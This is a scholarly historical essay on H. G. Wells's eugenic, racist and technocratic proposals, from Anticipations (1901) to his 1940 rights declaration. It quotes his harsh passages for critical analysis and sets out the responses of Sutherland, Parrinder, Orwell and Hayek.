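# H. G. Wells's eugenics and elitism, and their use in critiques of longtermism

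## The future society of Anticipations (1901)

Herbert George Wells (1866–1946) was an English novelist, journalist and political writer. Readers today know him mostly for early scientific romances such as *The Time Machine* (1895) and *The War of the Worlds* (1898), but in his lifetime he was almost as famous for his politics. Bell (2017), in *Pragmatic Utopianism and Race*, describes him as one of the most celebrated writers in the world in the first half of the twentieth century, and as an influential advocate of socialism and a single world state. In *Anticipations* (1901), a book of forecasts, Wells described a future in which a scientifically educated class takes over the world, keeps a large part of humanity from having children, and kills some of those who have them anyway. He later dropped parts of this programme, though scholars dispute how much.

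The book is being discussed again because of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Critics treat Wells as an early warning. He was a reformer who judged present conduct by its effect on people centuries away and concluded that many living people were obstacles to the future he wanted.

His conclusion is part of the history of eugenics, the attempt to improve a human population by influencing who has children. Francis Galton, a statistician and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word in 1883. Positive eugenics means encouraging people judged superior to have more children, and negative eugenics means preventing people judged inferior from having them. Both drew on a fear, common in Britain around 1900, that the population was in biological decline, or degeneration. In a 1996 letter to the London Review of Books, the Wells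 scholar Patrick Parrinder called the mood of those years a full-scale moral panic about the "rapid multiplication of the unfit".

### The classes that machines create

*Anticipations* ran as a magazine serial, came out as a book in November 1901 and had a second edition in 1902. In it, Wells (1902) promised a "sincerely intended forecast of the way things will probably go" in the new century. He began with railways and motor cars because he thought that transport and machinery decide what kinds of people a society contains, and that its politics and morals follow from that.

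Wells argued that before the steam engine, nearly every society had two main classes, those who worked the land and those who directed them. Machinery broke up this arrangement. Large machines cost more than a craftsman could afford, so industry had to borrow, which created a class of shareholders who drew income from property they never saw and had no duty to work for. Machines also undersold manual labour. Those ruined by this, and those who grew up with no way into useful work, became what Wells called the People of the Abyss, "without either property or any evident function in the social organism". He included criminals, casual labourers and the failures of every richer class.

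But Wells thought some people would still have to understand the machines. His example was the bicycle trade, which had drawn in watchmakers, blacksmiths, drapers and errand boys, and would keep only those who could go on learning as the bicycle changed. He expected mechanics like these, together with engineers, doctors, teachers and a new sort of soldier, to form a large educated class by about the year 2000. His fourth group, which he plainly disliked, was the financiers, brokers, managers and political organisers who live by handling other people's money and opinions.

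Wells called the educated class, once it became aware of itself, the New Republic. He expected it to take power without winning elections, as "a sort of outspoken Secret Society" that would grow inside business trusts, universities and publishing houses, gain control of the official governments, and eventually replace them. He thought war would speed this up, because the better organised nation would win. In the chapter on war he predicted that the dominant country before 2000 would be the one that most resolutely "educates, sterilizes, exports, or poisons its People of the Abyss". In the same sentence he recommends training engineers, discouraging gambling and taxing incompetent rich families out of existence.

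Wells had already undercut this remedy three chapters earlier, when he dismissed the scare about the multiplying unfit, arguing that people in the Abyss die young and leave few healthy descendants. He called the Abyss "a recruited class, not a breeding multitude", with new members falling into it as trades changed. If that is right, preventing births there would do little to shrink it, because mechanization would keep pushing new people in. He never reconciled this account with the one in chapter 9, where he calls the Abyss a breeding "hotbed" and makes preventing births his main policy.

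### The argument of chapter 9

The last chapter, "The Faith, Morals, and Public Policy of the New Republic", opens with a discussion of God, from which Wells derived a rule for ethics. He predicted that the New Republicans would believe in a purpose running through the universe but claim to know nothing more about the God behind it. Anyone who holds this belief, he argued, must accept that the way the world works is ultimately right, and if nature looks immoral by present standards, "we must reconsider these standards and reconstruct our ethics". This inference is very weak, because the fact that nature kills the feeble does not establish whether people ought to. The biologist T. H. Huxley, who had taught Wells, had argued in the 1890s that moral progress means resisting the struggle for existence, but Wells mentioned this position only to dismiss it as a lack of faith.

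Wells took his next premises from Malthus and Darwin. He thought Thomas Malthus, the economist of population, had shown that every scheme for a better society fails unless it controls population growth. Darwin's theory, in his view, had then destroyed the belief in human equality. "Whole masses of human population", Wells wrote, are inferior to others "in their claim upon the future". He was thus ranking living people by their worth to a society that did not exist yet.

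Wells's future society is a world state, and the New Republicans would frame their ethics around "the elaboration of that future world state to which all things are pointing". Wells denied that it would be a paradise. He imagined energetic, well-informed people, free of many miseries of his time but still struggling toward something larger. On the last page he wrote that the world "has a purpose greater than happiness".

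This aim implies two policies: positive eugenics, which favours the reproduction of "what is fine and efficient and beautiful in humanity", and negative eugenics, which checks that of "base and servile types". Wells called the two inseparable, but almost all the detail he gives is about the second. He relied on the efficient to have children out of a sense of duty. The typical engineer of his fourth chapter has three or four children and thinks a childless life a failure.

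Most of the measures against the "base" are informational or economic. The New Republic would let information about contraception spread freely, clear the slums, and write land laws to "keep the black, or yellow, or mean-white squatter on the move". It would make the upkeep of a child the first charge on its parents, ahead of the landlord's rent, so that no poor family could hope to gain by having one. Wells expected a little pressure to have a large effect, because he believed that most of the people concerned had large families through ignorance and did not want them. Parts of this resemble ordinary welfare policy, and the state would also take on a serious obligation as reserve guardian of every child. Having allowed a birth, it would owe that child food, care and schooling "to the full height of its possibilities".

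The new rulers would back the incentives with killing. Wells described people with heritable diseases or mental disorders, and people with an incurable craving for drink, as a small minority who would live "only on sufferance" and on the understanding that they had no children. He saw no reason to think that the rulers would "hesitate to kill when that sufferance is abused". They would also kill criminals whose whole conduct showed them unfit for free life, whether or not these criminals had children, and proof that a grave criminal was insane would count as "an added reason for death". The rulers would kill painlessly, with an opiate. They would regard suicide by the incurably ill, the melancholy and the helpless as a brave act of duty.

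Wells gave the scale of the scheme some pages later. He asked readers to picture a policy that kept "perhaps half the population of the world" from having children in each generation, with some people "restrained from" reproduction and others "tempted to evade" it. The next sentence is now probably the most notorious in the book: "This thing, this euthanasia of the weak and sensual, is possible."

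The Independent's *And the inferior swarms will have to die*, an extract from Michael Coren's hostile 1993 biography of Wells, quotes that sentence without the one before it and concludes that everybody who failed to fit in "would be put to death". The context rules out this reading, because "this thing" refers to half of humanity not reproducing, and the preceding pages deal with contraception and the cost of children. Wells uses "euthanasia", from the Greek for a good death, as a figure of speech for populations that end quietly because they leave no descendants.

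Even as a figure of speech, "euthanasia" could easily have suggested killing to a reader of 1901, especially since Wells had described killing earlier in the same chapter. *Euthanasia and Devolution in Speculative Fiction*, a study of late-Victorian writing, connects the period's euthanasia stories with the ideas of Malthus and Darwin, and gives its closest reading to Anthony Trollope's *The Fixed Period* (1882), a novel about the forced euthanasia of a socially undesirable class. The suppression of births was not going to be wholly voluntary. "Tempted" fits contraception, but "restrained" implies some kind of force, which Wells left unspecified. He foresaw death for a minority and pressure or compulsion for about half the world.

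### The passage on race

Toward the end of the chapter, Wells asked how the New Republic would treat "the inferior races", naming "the black", "the yellow man", and "the Jew", whom he called "that alleged termite in the civilized woodwork". His answer began, "Certainly not as races at all." The world state would have a common language and a common rule, and would admit anyone who met its standard, "white, black, red, or brown; the efficiency will be the test".

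Wells's argument about Jews was conditional. If they had an incurable tendency to live off the credit system, he argued, reforming that system would "abolish the Jew", and if they had no such tendency, there was no need to abolish them. He thought the reform more likely to abolish "the Caucasian solicitor". The passage is still unpleasant, with gibes about Jewish faces, dress and honesty, most of them followed by the remark that plenty of Gentiles are as bad. Wells ended it by predicting that Jews would intermarry and, in a century or so, cease to be physically distinct.

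Wells then turned to the "swarms of black, and brown, and dirty-white, and yellow people" who, in his view, do not meet the new needs of efficiency. He wrote that the world is "not a charitable institution" and concluded, "I take it they will have to go". So far as they fail to develop sane and vigorous personalities, he added, "it is their portion to die out and disappear".

Later writers have tended to shorten this passage. The Independent prints "black and brown and yellow people", leaving out "dirty-white". It also omits "Certainly not as races at all" and turns the conditional about Jews into an assertion. John Sutherland, reviewing books on Wells for the London Review of Books in 1995, promised "the whole passage" but gave the same shortened wording. He also wrote that no clear answer follows Wells's questions about the races, although the answer is the next sentence. The cuts make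 Wells condemn peoples by their colour, whereas in the full passage he condemns the inefficient of every colour, including poor whites.

The full version is still racist, because Wells used racial stereotypes to predict who would fail a test that he called individual. At the start of the chapter, he forecast that "a vast proportion of the black and brown races" would join the rejected of the white and yellow civilizations. *Anticipations of the Reaction of Mechanical and Scientific Progress upon Human Life* (Wells, 1901), the magazine text of the same chapter, is more explicit. It includes a footnote, absent from the 1902 book, to his claim that undesirable human types would willingly die out with a little encouragement. In the footnote, Wells mocked the "Yellow Peril", the fear that Asian peoples would overrun the West, because the alarmists had overlooked this tendency. As evidence, he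 cited infanticide among the Chinese and black people's quick adoption of "European vices".

Wells rejected much of the race theory of his day. In chapter 7 he denied that Europeans divide into pure races, writing that there was no Teutonic or Celtic race and never had been. Bell takes this attack on prevailing theories of race seriously as part of Wells's social thought, but also stresses its limits. Those limits are easy to see in *Anticipations*, where Wells went on to forecast a federation of white English-speaking peoples that would "protect or dominate or actually administer" most of the non-white British Empire.

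### Forecast or recommendation

A defender of Wells can answer that he was only predicting. The magazine serial carried the heading "An Experiment in Prophecy". Most of the harsh sentences in chapter 9 have "the men of the New Republic" as their subject, with "I imagine" or "I anticipate" nearby. After the passage on killing the diseased and the insane, Wells explained that he could not see how these men would think otherwise "on the principles they will profess", as someone might write when working out other people's opinions. He also admitted, as an honest forecaster might, that he had not made up his mind about where marriage was heading.

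Wells also argued for these views in his own voice. He called present civilization "a sexual lunatic", and a poor and sickly couple with ten or twelve children "a horrible and criminal thing". He wrote that only by measures like the New Republic's "can progress escape being clogged" by the people whom its own security keeps alive. Death, nature's old way of stopping the weak from breeding, "must in some cases still be called in" to assist humanity. In the passage on race, he wrote "they will have to go" and then, in the next sentence, "they have to go", adding "as I see it", which marks the view as his own.

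The magazine text and Wells's own description of the book also suggest that *Anticipations* was more than a neutral forecast. Wells opened the magazine text with a line from Archdall Reid, a writer on human evolution, warning that if "we" do not act quickly and mercifully, "Nature will do it slowly and with infinite cruelty". The Independent quotes him describing the book as "designed to undermine and destroy the monarch, monogamy and respectability".

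However, Wells proposed no law for the Britain of 1901, set out no procedure for deciding who was unfit, and did not estimate how many people the opiate would kill. He expressed approval of the men who would do the killing in the future, but he did not ask his readers to start it.

Wells's own theory of ethics, however, leaves little room to separate prediction from endorsement. If right conduct is whatever serves the direction the universe is moving, then showing that the New Republic will prevail also shows that it is right. Wells accepted this inference. In the chapter on war, he had called the coming power of the trained specialist "the power of saints, the power of the thing that is provably right".

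## What Wells gave up and what he kept, 1903 to 1940

Wells began revising *Anticipations* within a year of publishing it and was still doing so in 1940. His 1901 programme combined killing some of the people judged unfit, forcibly preventing others from having children, breeding selectively from the best, and ranking the races. He rejected selective breeding from the best in 1903, and by 1905 he had dropped the racial ranking and nearly all of the killing. He still approved of compulsory sterilization in 1930 and came out against it only in 1940, partly because of objections that better science could remove.

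### Breeding for chosen traits

In *Mankind in the Making* (1903), the sequel to *Anticipations*, Wells still judged politics by its effect on births. In the chapter on the birth supply, which HackerNoon reprints, he asked readers to imagine every statesman, philanthropist and party gathered in one hall. A spout that nobody can stop drops a baby into the hall every eight seconds. He thought their job was to get better births and to do better by the babies who arrived.

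But he now rejected Galton's idea that the state should breed people for good qualities. A breeder has to know which traits he wants and how parents pass them on. Wells wrote that people were "not a bit clear what points to breed for", and he thought nobody knew how those points were inherited. He argued that beauty, health, ability and genius are loose names for many different mixtures of characteristics, so two gifted parents may have quite different gifts. He said the same of criminality and alcoholism, allowing only that some specific diseases might be an exception. Research into heredity, he wrote, urgently needed support.

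This objection would weaken as knowledge improved. It also counts against negative eugenics, because a government cannot breed out criminality without being able to define it. Wells did not take the argument that far. He wanted the state to set standards for the care of children and to charge parents who fell below them. He also wanted a minimum wage high enough that employers would stop hiring the least capable workers, whom he still called people of the Abyss. "They would exist, but they would not multiply," he wrote. From the age of fifteen, weaker pupils would go into jobs unlikely to support a large family. Wells was in effect using poverty and poor schoolwork as signs of bad heredity, which he had argued nobody could identify.

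### The reply to Galton

On 16 May 1904 Galton put his case for eugenics to the newly formed Sociological Society in London. Caleb Saleeby, a eugenicist, recalled the talk in *The Progress of Eugenics* (1914) as a "public launching" before a small audience. Wells, commenting on the talk, repeated his view from the year before that consciously selecting the best people for reproduction would be impossible. He added that nature's way had always been "to slay the hindmost", and that the only alternative was to keep such people from being born. Any hope of improving the human stock, he said, lay in "the sterilisation of failures".

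This is hard to reconcile with the argument of 1903. If heredity is too complicated for anyone to pick out the successes, the same should be true of the failures, unless "failures" means only people with a few well-understood diseases. The list of failures Wells drew up in his next book was much longer than that.

### Exile in place of execution

Wells wrote in the preface to *A Modern Utopia* (1905) that he wanted to correct the two earlier books "in some particulars". The new book describes a twin of the Earth under a world state governed by a voluntary order, the samurai. Wells warned readers not to take the fictional narrator's voice for his own. The warning only partly distances him from the book's ideas, because in the signed preface he called this utopia "more desirable than the world in which I live".

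The largest change is in whom the state would kill. The narrator says that Utopia would have no "lethal chambers". Wells's defenders often quote this phrase, but they less often add the exception that follows, that Utopia would kill babies born with severe deformities or diseases. It would kill no one else, not even murderers. The narrator argues that it would be unjust for a state to let people be born, fail to educate them, and then punish them with death for how they turned out. In *Anticipations* Wells had made the state responsible for every child whose birth it permitted, and he now extended that responsibility to adults.

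Utopia would still remove many of these adults from society. They include "idiots and lunatics", drunkards, drug-takers, people with certain transmissible diseases, thieves, cheats and the violent. A third crime or a seventh offence of drunkenness would send someone to an island guarded by patrol boats. The state would also "secure itself against any children from these people". The critic John Sutherland takes this to mean sterilization. He is probably right, given what Wells had said to Galton, although keeping men and women on separate islands would have the same effect.

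People outside the islands would qualify for parenthood only if they were solvent, old enough, free of transmissible disease and clear of unexpiated crime. If a couple had a child without qualifying, the state would raise the child and treat the cost as the parents' debt. If they did it again, the state would make sure they had no more. Dull but harmless people would be only mildly discouraged from having children, since Wells thought every generation would produce some dull people.

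### The dispute of 1995–96

In the winter of 1995–96, scholars argued in the London Review of Books over how much of this was really a retreat. Patrick Parrinder had claimed that soon after *Anticipations*, Wells took steps to remove both racism and eugenics from his thought. Michael Foot, a former leader of the Labour Party, accepted this claim in an admiring biography of Wells. Sutherland, reviewing both men, agreed about racism but rejected the claim about eugenics.

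Sutherland's main evidence was Wells's 1904 remark, which he had traced to Galton's papers. He took it for a note meant only for Galton and called it a "smoking gun". He argued that Wells privately recognized only two options, killing people and sterilizing them. He thought this put Wells on the "ultra-hard wing" of the eugenics movement, and that Wells's views were if anything nastier in 1904 than in 1900.

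Parrinder replied that Wells had made the remark at a public meeting, and that it was printed with Galton's essay in *Sociological Papers* (1905), where anyone following the debate could read it. Bell, writing two decades later, cites Wells's comments from the same volume. Parrinder also pointed out that "slaying the hindmost" described natural selection. This is the better reading, because Wells proposes preventing births as an alternative to the killing that already happens in nature.

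Committed eugenicists did not regard Wells as an extremist on their side. The Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, an ardent eugenicist, wrote of Wells's "distrust of eugenics" in his *Nature* review of *A Modern Utopia*, as Parrinder noted. According to Bell, Schiller had written to Wells in November 1903 to criticize his scepticism.

So Sutherland was wrong about the secrecy, and wrong that Wells had not softened at all, since exile is milder than a fatal dose of opiate. But the remark is just as harsh when made in public, and *A Modern Utopia* described the islands openly. Parrinder himself conceded that eugenic legislation "does remain in force" there, which contradicts his claim that Wells set about expunging eugenics. He also maintained that in 1904 Wells was calling for research into sterilization, not immediate action. That fits *Mankind in the Making*, but nothing in the words Sutherland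 quoted limits them to research, so Sutherland's charge about sterilization stands even though the remark was not secret.

Foot dismissed the matter as Wells's "youthful excursions" into a fashionable debate. Sutherland answered that Wells was 40 in 1905. He was 38 for most of that year, but that is still hardly youthful. Foot's case on fascism was stronger. Sutherland had speculated that Wells might have disbelieved the evidence of what the Nazis did, had he lived to see it. Wells lived until August 1946, and Foot showed that he had attacked Mussolini from the 1920s and denounced the Nazis in print just before the war. Once the war began, Wells protested that the British government had suppressed evidence of the persecution of the Jews.

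### Race and empire after 1901

All three men accepted only one of the changes, the one on race, at least in outline. In the chapter "Race in Utopia", Wells denied that any race is inferior. He argued that people within a group, Jews included, differ physically from one another more than the group differs from its neighbours. When another character objects to racial mixing, the narrator cheerfully says he expects it, including marriages between Chinese men and white women. Sutherland, who was critical of the book, thought that Martin Luther King could have quoted most of the chapter without embarrassment.

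Sutherland attributed the change partly to Wells's disgust at the racism of his fellow members of the socialist Fabian Society. His example was a pamphlet in which Sidney Webb worried about Britain "gradually falling to the Irish and the Jews". But Webb published it in 1907, so it cannot itself have prompted a book published in 1905.

Wells largely kept to the new position. In 1906, after visiting the United States and meeting the Black educator Booker T. Washington, he wrote admiringly of Black Americans' effort to live well in a civilization that begrudged them a place. In 1931 he signed a protest against the death sentences passed on the Scottsboro Boys, a group of Black teenagers in Alabama. In 1943 he called the South African government a "petty white tyranny". Bell records that W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black American sociologist, invoked Wells in 1920 as a sympathetic anti-imperialist.

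Foot went further, claiming that Wells preached to the end of his life that no race was fit to rule another. Foot cited *The War of the Worlds*, in which Wells had compared the Martians' conduct with that of the British in Tasmania. But *Anticipations*, which forecast white English-speaking rule over much of the empire, came out three years after that novel.

Wells remained hostile to Jewish identity long after he had stopped ranking races. In *The Anatomy of Frustration* (1936) he presented Jewish culture as both a provocation to the Nazi movement and a model for it. His defenders are right that he was attacking a culture, not a race, and that he was just as rude about Catholics and monarchists, but it was Jews whom Germany had stripped of citizenship the year before. Wells later regretted his attitude and sent an apology to the Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann.

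### Sterilization in The Science of Life

Wells returned to eugenics in *The Science of Life* (1930), a popular survey of biology. He wrote it with his son, the zoologist G. P. Wells, and Julian Huxley, a biologist who later promoted transhumanism. Any given sentence may be by a co-author, but Wells put his name to the whole book.

Like the remark of 1904, their argument starts from the claim that nature improves a species by killing. They wrote that modern conditions have largely stopped the killing, so biological progress will end unless people find a substitute. They looked to eugenics for one, but conceded that positive eugenics "remains a dream". Negative eugenics was already under way in several American states, where surgeons sterilized some people with mental disabilities by tying the tubes that carry eggs or sperm. California alone had performed six thousand of these operations,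 and they thought it "would be difficult to find fault with the results". Since California law did not require the patient's consent, this amounts to approval of compulsory sterilization.

They thought a British government report of 1929 showed a "pressing need" for such measures. According to the report, the number of people classed as mental defectives had doubled between 1906 and 1927, while the population grew by 14 per cent. They attributed the rise to better care, which kept more disabled children alive to become parents. A more thorough count would also have raised the number.

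Apart from this group, they found little evidence of degeneration. They doubted that the prosperous were biologically better than labourers, since meanness and luck can make a person rich, and they dismissed much of the talk about the unfit multiplying. But they believed there was a further class of slum-dwellers, the "unteachables", who were too "stupid or shiftless" to use contraception. They wanted to eliminate this class without any "suspicion of harshness or brutality", and suggested that many of its members "might be bribed or otherwise persuaded to accept voluntary sterilization".

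*The Science of Life* shows that Wells still had doubts about breeding from the best and an interest in sterilization, both of which had lasted since 1903. Sutherland wrote that Wells moved from negative to positive eugenics over the decades, but the book shows nearly the reverse.

### The declaration of 1940

In October 1939, a few weeks into the Second World War, Wells wrote to *The Times* to urge a public debate on what Britain was fighting for, and he followed the letter with a draft declaration of the rights of man. The *Daily Herald*, a Labour newspaper, took up the idea, hosted a debate in its pages in early 1940, and sponsored a committee to revise the text. Lord Sankey, a former Lord Chancellor, chaired the committee, and Wells was its driving force. The committee produced the Sankey Declaration, which was presented in *The Rights of Man*, a Penguin paperback of 1940. The University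 of Illinois Library describes the book as the committee's collaborative work and holds translations into many European, African and Asian languages. In *The Common Sense of War and Peace* (1940), Wells wrote that the declaration was meant to tell "the common man everywhere and the decent enemy citizen" where they stood.

Wells printed a draft of his own in *The New World Order* (1940). Its ninth clause forbids "mutilation or sterilisation" of anyone without that person's "deliberate consent, freely given". This rules out the Californian operations and probably the scheme for the "unteachables" as well, since consent obtained by bribing someone whom the authorities consider too stupid to use contraception would be unlikely to meet that standard. Other clauses would have ruled out the islands of 1905, because they limited prison terms to fifteen years and required an authority that confined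 someone as dangerous through mental abnormality to renew the finding every year.

The draft's first clause gives everyone, "without distinction of race, of colour" or belief, a claim to food and medical care. Wells based this claim on the grounds that a man comes into the world "through no fault of his own" and is a joint heir to what earlier generations have built up. The clause therefore gave a right to support to the people Wells had said in 1901 "will have to go".

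Wells still accepted some killing. The draft allows the death penalty, although he pointed out that any country could abolish it. In *The Common Sense of War and Peace* he suggested that treason to the people might be the only capital offence, and wrote that Huey Long, the Louisiana politician assassinated in 1935, was "very properly murdered". He now justified killing by people's political conduct rather than their heredity.

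*The Rights of Man* explains why the declaration excludes compulsory sterilization. Genetics was not yet "sufficiently sure of itself" to justify sterilizing people for the traits they might transmit. Even if it were, "human nature as it is at present revolts against the idea" of doing so without consent. Wells calls positive eugenics "mere speculation", as he had in effect since 1903. He sees no reason to forbid sterilization to "a willing adult who finds his desires at war with his conscience".

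John Partington, a historian of Wells's political thought, argues that Wells later came to treat eugenics as a matter of personal choice rather than public policy. Wells's wording in 1940 supports this reading, because it lets adults decide for themselves whether to become parents, a decision he had given to the state in 1905. But the change came late and was not gradual, since only ten years earlier Wells had endorsed operations that patients had no right to refuse.

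Both of the reasons Wells gave in *The Rights of Man* are provisional. Knowledge of genetics might become more certain, and *The Science of Life* had predicted that it would "in a little while". Wells also wrote "at present", which leaves open the possibility that public feeling might change. Neither reason is that sterilizing people against their will wrongs them. Germany's compulsory sterilization law of 1933 may have shown Wells what such a power could do, but he did not give it as a reason.

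Wells's draft declaration rules out compulsory sterilization more firmly than the reasons given for the ban do. Those reasons would allow a government to bring it back once the genetics was good enough and the public had stopped objecting. A government bound by the draft could not, because the ninth clause requires the consent of the person being sterilized. The last clause also forbids anyone to qualify the declaration or depart from it "upon any pretext whatever", which would include a better science of heredity.

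## Rule by an educated few for the sake of the future

By 1940 Wells publicly opposed sterilizing people without their consent, but he still wanted a trained minority to plan the world's economy on everyone's behalf. This is a kind of technocracy, or rule by people chosen for their expert knowledge rather than by election.

A country can have eugenics without technocracy, as California did when its elected legislature authorized sterilization. An unelected board of engineers could likewise run a country without trying to control who has children. The New Republic that Wells proposed in 1901 combined the two. Over the next forty years he continued to support rule by the educated, but he repeatedly changed his mind about how they would gain power and who could take it away from them.

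### The samurai

In *A Modern Utopia* the samurai run the world state, and any healthy adult aged about twenty-five or older can apply to join. Candidates must know the order's canon of edifying literature and pass the examination at the end of college. About one student in ten fails it, but anyone can retake it later in life. Members must then keep the Rule, a code that forbids alcohol, tobacco, betting, acting, keeping servants and buying goods to resell at a profit. Every year they spend at least seven days alone in the wilderness, without books, money or any means of making a fire.

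These tests select for self-control more than expertise. The order's founders also required a professional qualification or some solid achievement, but by the time of the story this is a formality that playing the violin well can satisfy. When the narrator objects that examinations will shut out gifted but unstable people, his host replies that the order does not want them. The samurai are therefore only partly a technocracy, since their claim to rule rests as much on character as on knowledge.

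The samurai have nearly complete power. They are the judges, lawyers, doctors, head teachers and large employers, and only they can vote. Every three years a jury decides whether to keep each official or order a new election, but all the jurors are samurai. At least a tenth of the supreme assembly must come from outside the order, because Wells thought good government needed "a sort of wisdom that comes of sin and laxness", but people outside the order do not elect these members. If they dislike how the samurai govern, they can join the order and accept the Rule, or put up with the government. They cannot emigrate, because there is only one state.

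Wells argued that nobody could complain of unjust exclusion from an order open to the whole world. That answers the charge that the samurai are a closed caste, but a man who will not give up wine still has to live under their laws and has no say in them. The order is also less open than it looks, because the samurai marry mostly among themselves and their children usually join. Married women in the order must have children if they want to stay both married and in it. Wells still refused to breed people for chosen qualities, but he expected a very large share of the future population to descend from the samurai, which is positive eugenics in effect.

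Wells did recognise that the steady, capable people who ruled his Utopia were the ones most likely to stop it changing. In his account of history, creative minds found a state, efficient administrators take over from them, and the state then loses its ability to adapt. He wanted a society that was "not static but kinetic", so Utopia supports more than a million people in research and creative work and leaves them largely to themselves. But creative people who do not keep the Rule cannot vote, although the samurai give them money and honour.

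### The Open Conspiracy

In *The Open Conspiracy*, Wells (1928) replaced the samurai with a loose movement of small groups. Students, friends or people who worked together would meet to study history and biology and spread the idea of a world state. They would recruit people who agreed that all existing governments were provisional, that the world had to control its population, and that citizens should refuse to serve in nationalist wars. As the movement grew and took in officials and industrialists, it would "become itself a world direction".

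This directorate would control credit, transport and the production of staple goods. It would also manage population, including "the birthrate of specific types" if the community thought that desirable. Wells was therefore still giving his experts eugenic powers in 1928. He wanted the world's affairs "managed by suitably equipped groups of the most interested, intelligent and devoted people". He thought a world parliament would not work because there were too many languages, and he left open whether the governing bodies would be elected.

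Wells relied on criticism instead of elections. He wrote that man is "never quite trustworthy in the dark", and he wanted every step toward world unity to be open to free comment, even if this slowed the movement and lost it tactical advantage. He thought a conspiracy that merely seized power might be "the exact reverse of success". These are better safeguards than anything in *Anticipations*. He also said that criticism should be powerful enough to "modify or supersede" bad direction, but he did not explain how. Without a vote, a court or some other procedure, critics cannot remove a directorate even after showing that it has failed.

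Wells did not think the directorate would need to coerce many people. A central bureau would survey the planet's resources and publish what ought to be done with them, and people would follow its advice as they follow a map. "A map imposes no will on anyone," he wrote. But unlike a map, the bureau would also "apportion productive activities and control distribution", so a factory owner who rejected its advice might get no coal.

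Wells also expected some people to resist, and wrote that where persuasion failed, the movement "must become a fighting force". He thought that the Atlantic powers should impose disarmament and free speech on the rest of the world, and that liberals were wrong to condemn all interference in "less advanced regions" as imperialism. Creating the world community would require "toil, suffering and blood". Most of the suffering he described was that of the conspirators, who might face prison or death for their ideas, but a war to pacify the planet would also kill people who had never volunteered for it.

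*Open Conspirators Seek Similar*, Hall's study of Wells's correspondence, describes letters about the book from research chemists, a baron, teenagers and a pensioner, many of whom asked how to join. One man planned a "disciplined and militant group". Wells would not lead them, and in the 1933 edition he ruled out a single organization because he thought it would harden into an orthodoxy, as Christianity and Communism had done.

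### The Oxford speech of 1932

A year before that edition came out, Wells had called for nearly the opposite in a speech to the Liberal Summer School at Oxford. He spoke at the end of July 1932, hoping to revive a Liberal Party that had been in decline since the First World War. *British Labour Party*, a newspaper dispatch sent from London on 1 August, reports that he called Labour an utter failure. *Time* described Wells's own proposal as "a sort of diluted British Fascism". He told the young Liberals that he was looking for "liberal Fascisti" and "enlightened Nazis", who would replace slow parliamentary government with a disciplined movement that was one with the state.

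*After Democracy* (1932), The Spectator's review of the book in which Wells reprinted the speech, reports that he advised his audience to study Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits. He said that reason alone was not moving people and that a private order of devoted men would have to come before any public order. Jesuits obey their superiors, and the laity cannot vote them out. A party that has merged with the state is just as hard to remove, so in the speech Wells dropped even the weak checks of 1928.

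Wells did not adopt fascist doctrine. Crawford (2009), in *h g wells liberal fascist enlightened nazi*, quotes a 1924 essay in which Wells attacked the rulers of both Moscow and Rome as a minority "conceited enough to believe" that they understood human life and could terrorize everyone into happiness. In September 1933, eight months after Hitler came to power, he denounced the Nazi regime and its book burnings at a birthday luncheon, in a speech reported as *The Clumsy Lout*. At Oxford he wanted the devotion and discipline of the fascist movements to serve liberal ends. But he already distrusted parliaments before those movements arose, and City Journal's *The Godfather of American Liberalism* dates his break with democracy to *Anticipations*, long before Mussolini took power.

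It is doubtful that anyone could adopt the discipline of the Communist and Fascist orders without the rest. The Spectator's reviewer, who admired Wells, pointed out that these orders got their force from suppressing inconvenient facts. The reviewer thought an order could face all the facts and keep its intensity only if each member reached a philosophy of life that placed him, the order and civilization within some larger design. Another reason for doubt is that a minority sure enough of its plan to replace parliament must have the conceit Wells described in his 1924 essay.

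### Objections from Wells's contemporaries

*Wells, Hitler and the World State* (Orwell, 1941) opens with Wells's claims from early 1941 that German air power was largely spent and that the German army hardly existed as a threat. The army had since overrun the Balkans and invaded Russia. Germany lost the war four years later, but Wells had badly underestimated its strength.

Orwell thought Wells's mistake came from a lifelong habit of dividing the world into science, order and aeroplanes on one side and war, nationalism and horses on the other. On this view Hitler was a relic who was bound to fail. But Nazi Germany had the planning, the state-funded science and the aeroplanes, "all in the service of ideas appropriate to the Stone Age". Wells's case for putting the scientifically trained in charge had assumed that scientific training more or less makes people humane, and Nazi Germany showed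 that it does not. Orwell also complained that Wells never explained how to get a world state when no great power would submit to one. Orwell did not object to planning as such, and thought Wells was probably right that a planned society run by scientists would prevail in the end.

The Marxist critic Christopher Caudwell made a simpler objection in the 1930s, in *H.G. Wells, A Study in Utopianism*. He compared Wells to a tailor whose yardstick changes length every night. Caudwell saw no cause to blame the public for distrusting reason if one man could reason his way to "Samurai-bosses", liberal fascism, an open conspiracy and a democratic world federation in turn. This is rather unfair to a writer who revised his views in public for forty years. But a ruler's plans cannot be revised as easily as a book, and people would have had to live under whichever version of these schemes was in force.

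The economist Friedrich Hayek (1944) argued in *The Road to Serfdom* that a planned economy cannot respect individual rights, whatever the planners intend. He defined the rule of law as government bound by rules announced in advance, so that people can foresee how it will use force and plan their lives accordingly. He argued that a central planner cannot work this way, because someone has to decide how many pigs to raise and how many buses to run, and no general rule settles such questions. Each decision favours some people over others, so the planner ends up ranking people's needs and enforcing the ranking. Hayek compared the two systems to "providing signposts and commanding people which road to take". Wells had said that his bureau would be a map, but on Hayek's argument a bureau that controls distribution gives commands.

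At the end of the same chapter, Hayek turned to Wells by name. He was amazed that a leading advocate of central planning had also written a declaration of the rights of man. Wells did both in *The New World Order*, where "Socialism Unavoidable" comes four sections before the declaration. Hayek argued that the rights would obstruct the plan, and that Wells had half noticed this and qualified them so heavily that they protected nobody. The declaration let people buy and sell freely so far as this was compatible with the common welfare, but every restriction on trade is supposed to serve the common welfare. It promised a free choice among the jobs open to a person without specifying who decided which jobs were open. Hayek also asked how the press could be free if the planners controlled the supply of paper.

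Hayek is convincing about these clauses but less so about the declaration as a whole, since its ban on forced sterilization and its fifteen-year limit on prison terms do not interfere with running a coal mine. British governments after 1945 nationalized coal and the railways without abolishing elections or the opposition press. But Hayek's target was a plan for the entire economy, which is what Wells wanted, at least for staple goods. In a later chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek warns that a planner facing so large a task must sort people into "a few categories of readily interchangeable units". Wells had already divided all of humanity into the creative, the capable, the dull and the base in 1905. He admitted that the classes were crude and fitted no individual exactly, and said the state was "bound to disregard" what was distinctive about a person.

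### Bowler and Gray

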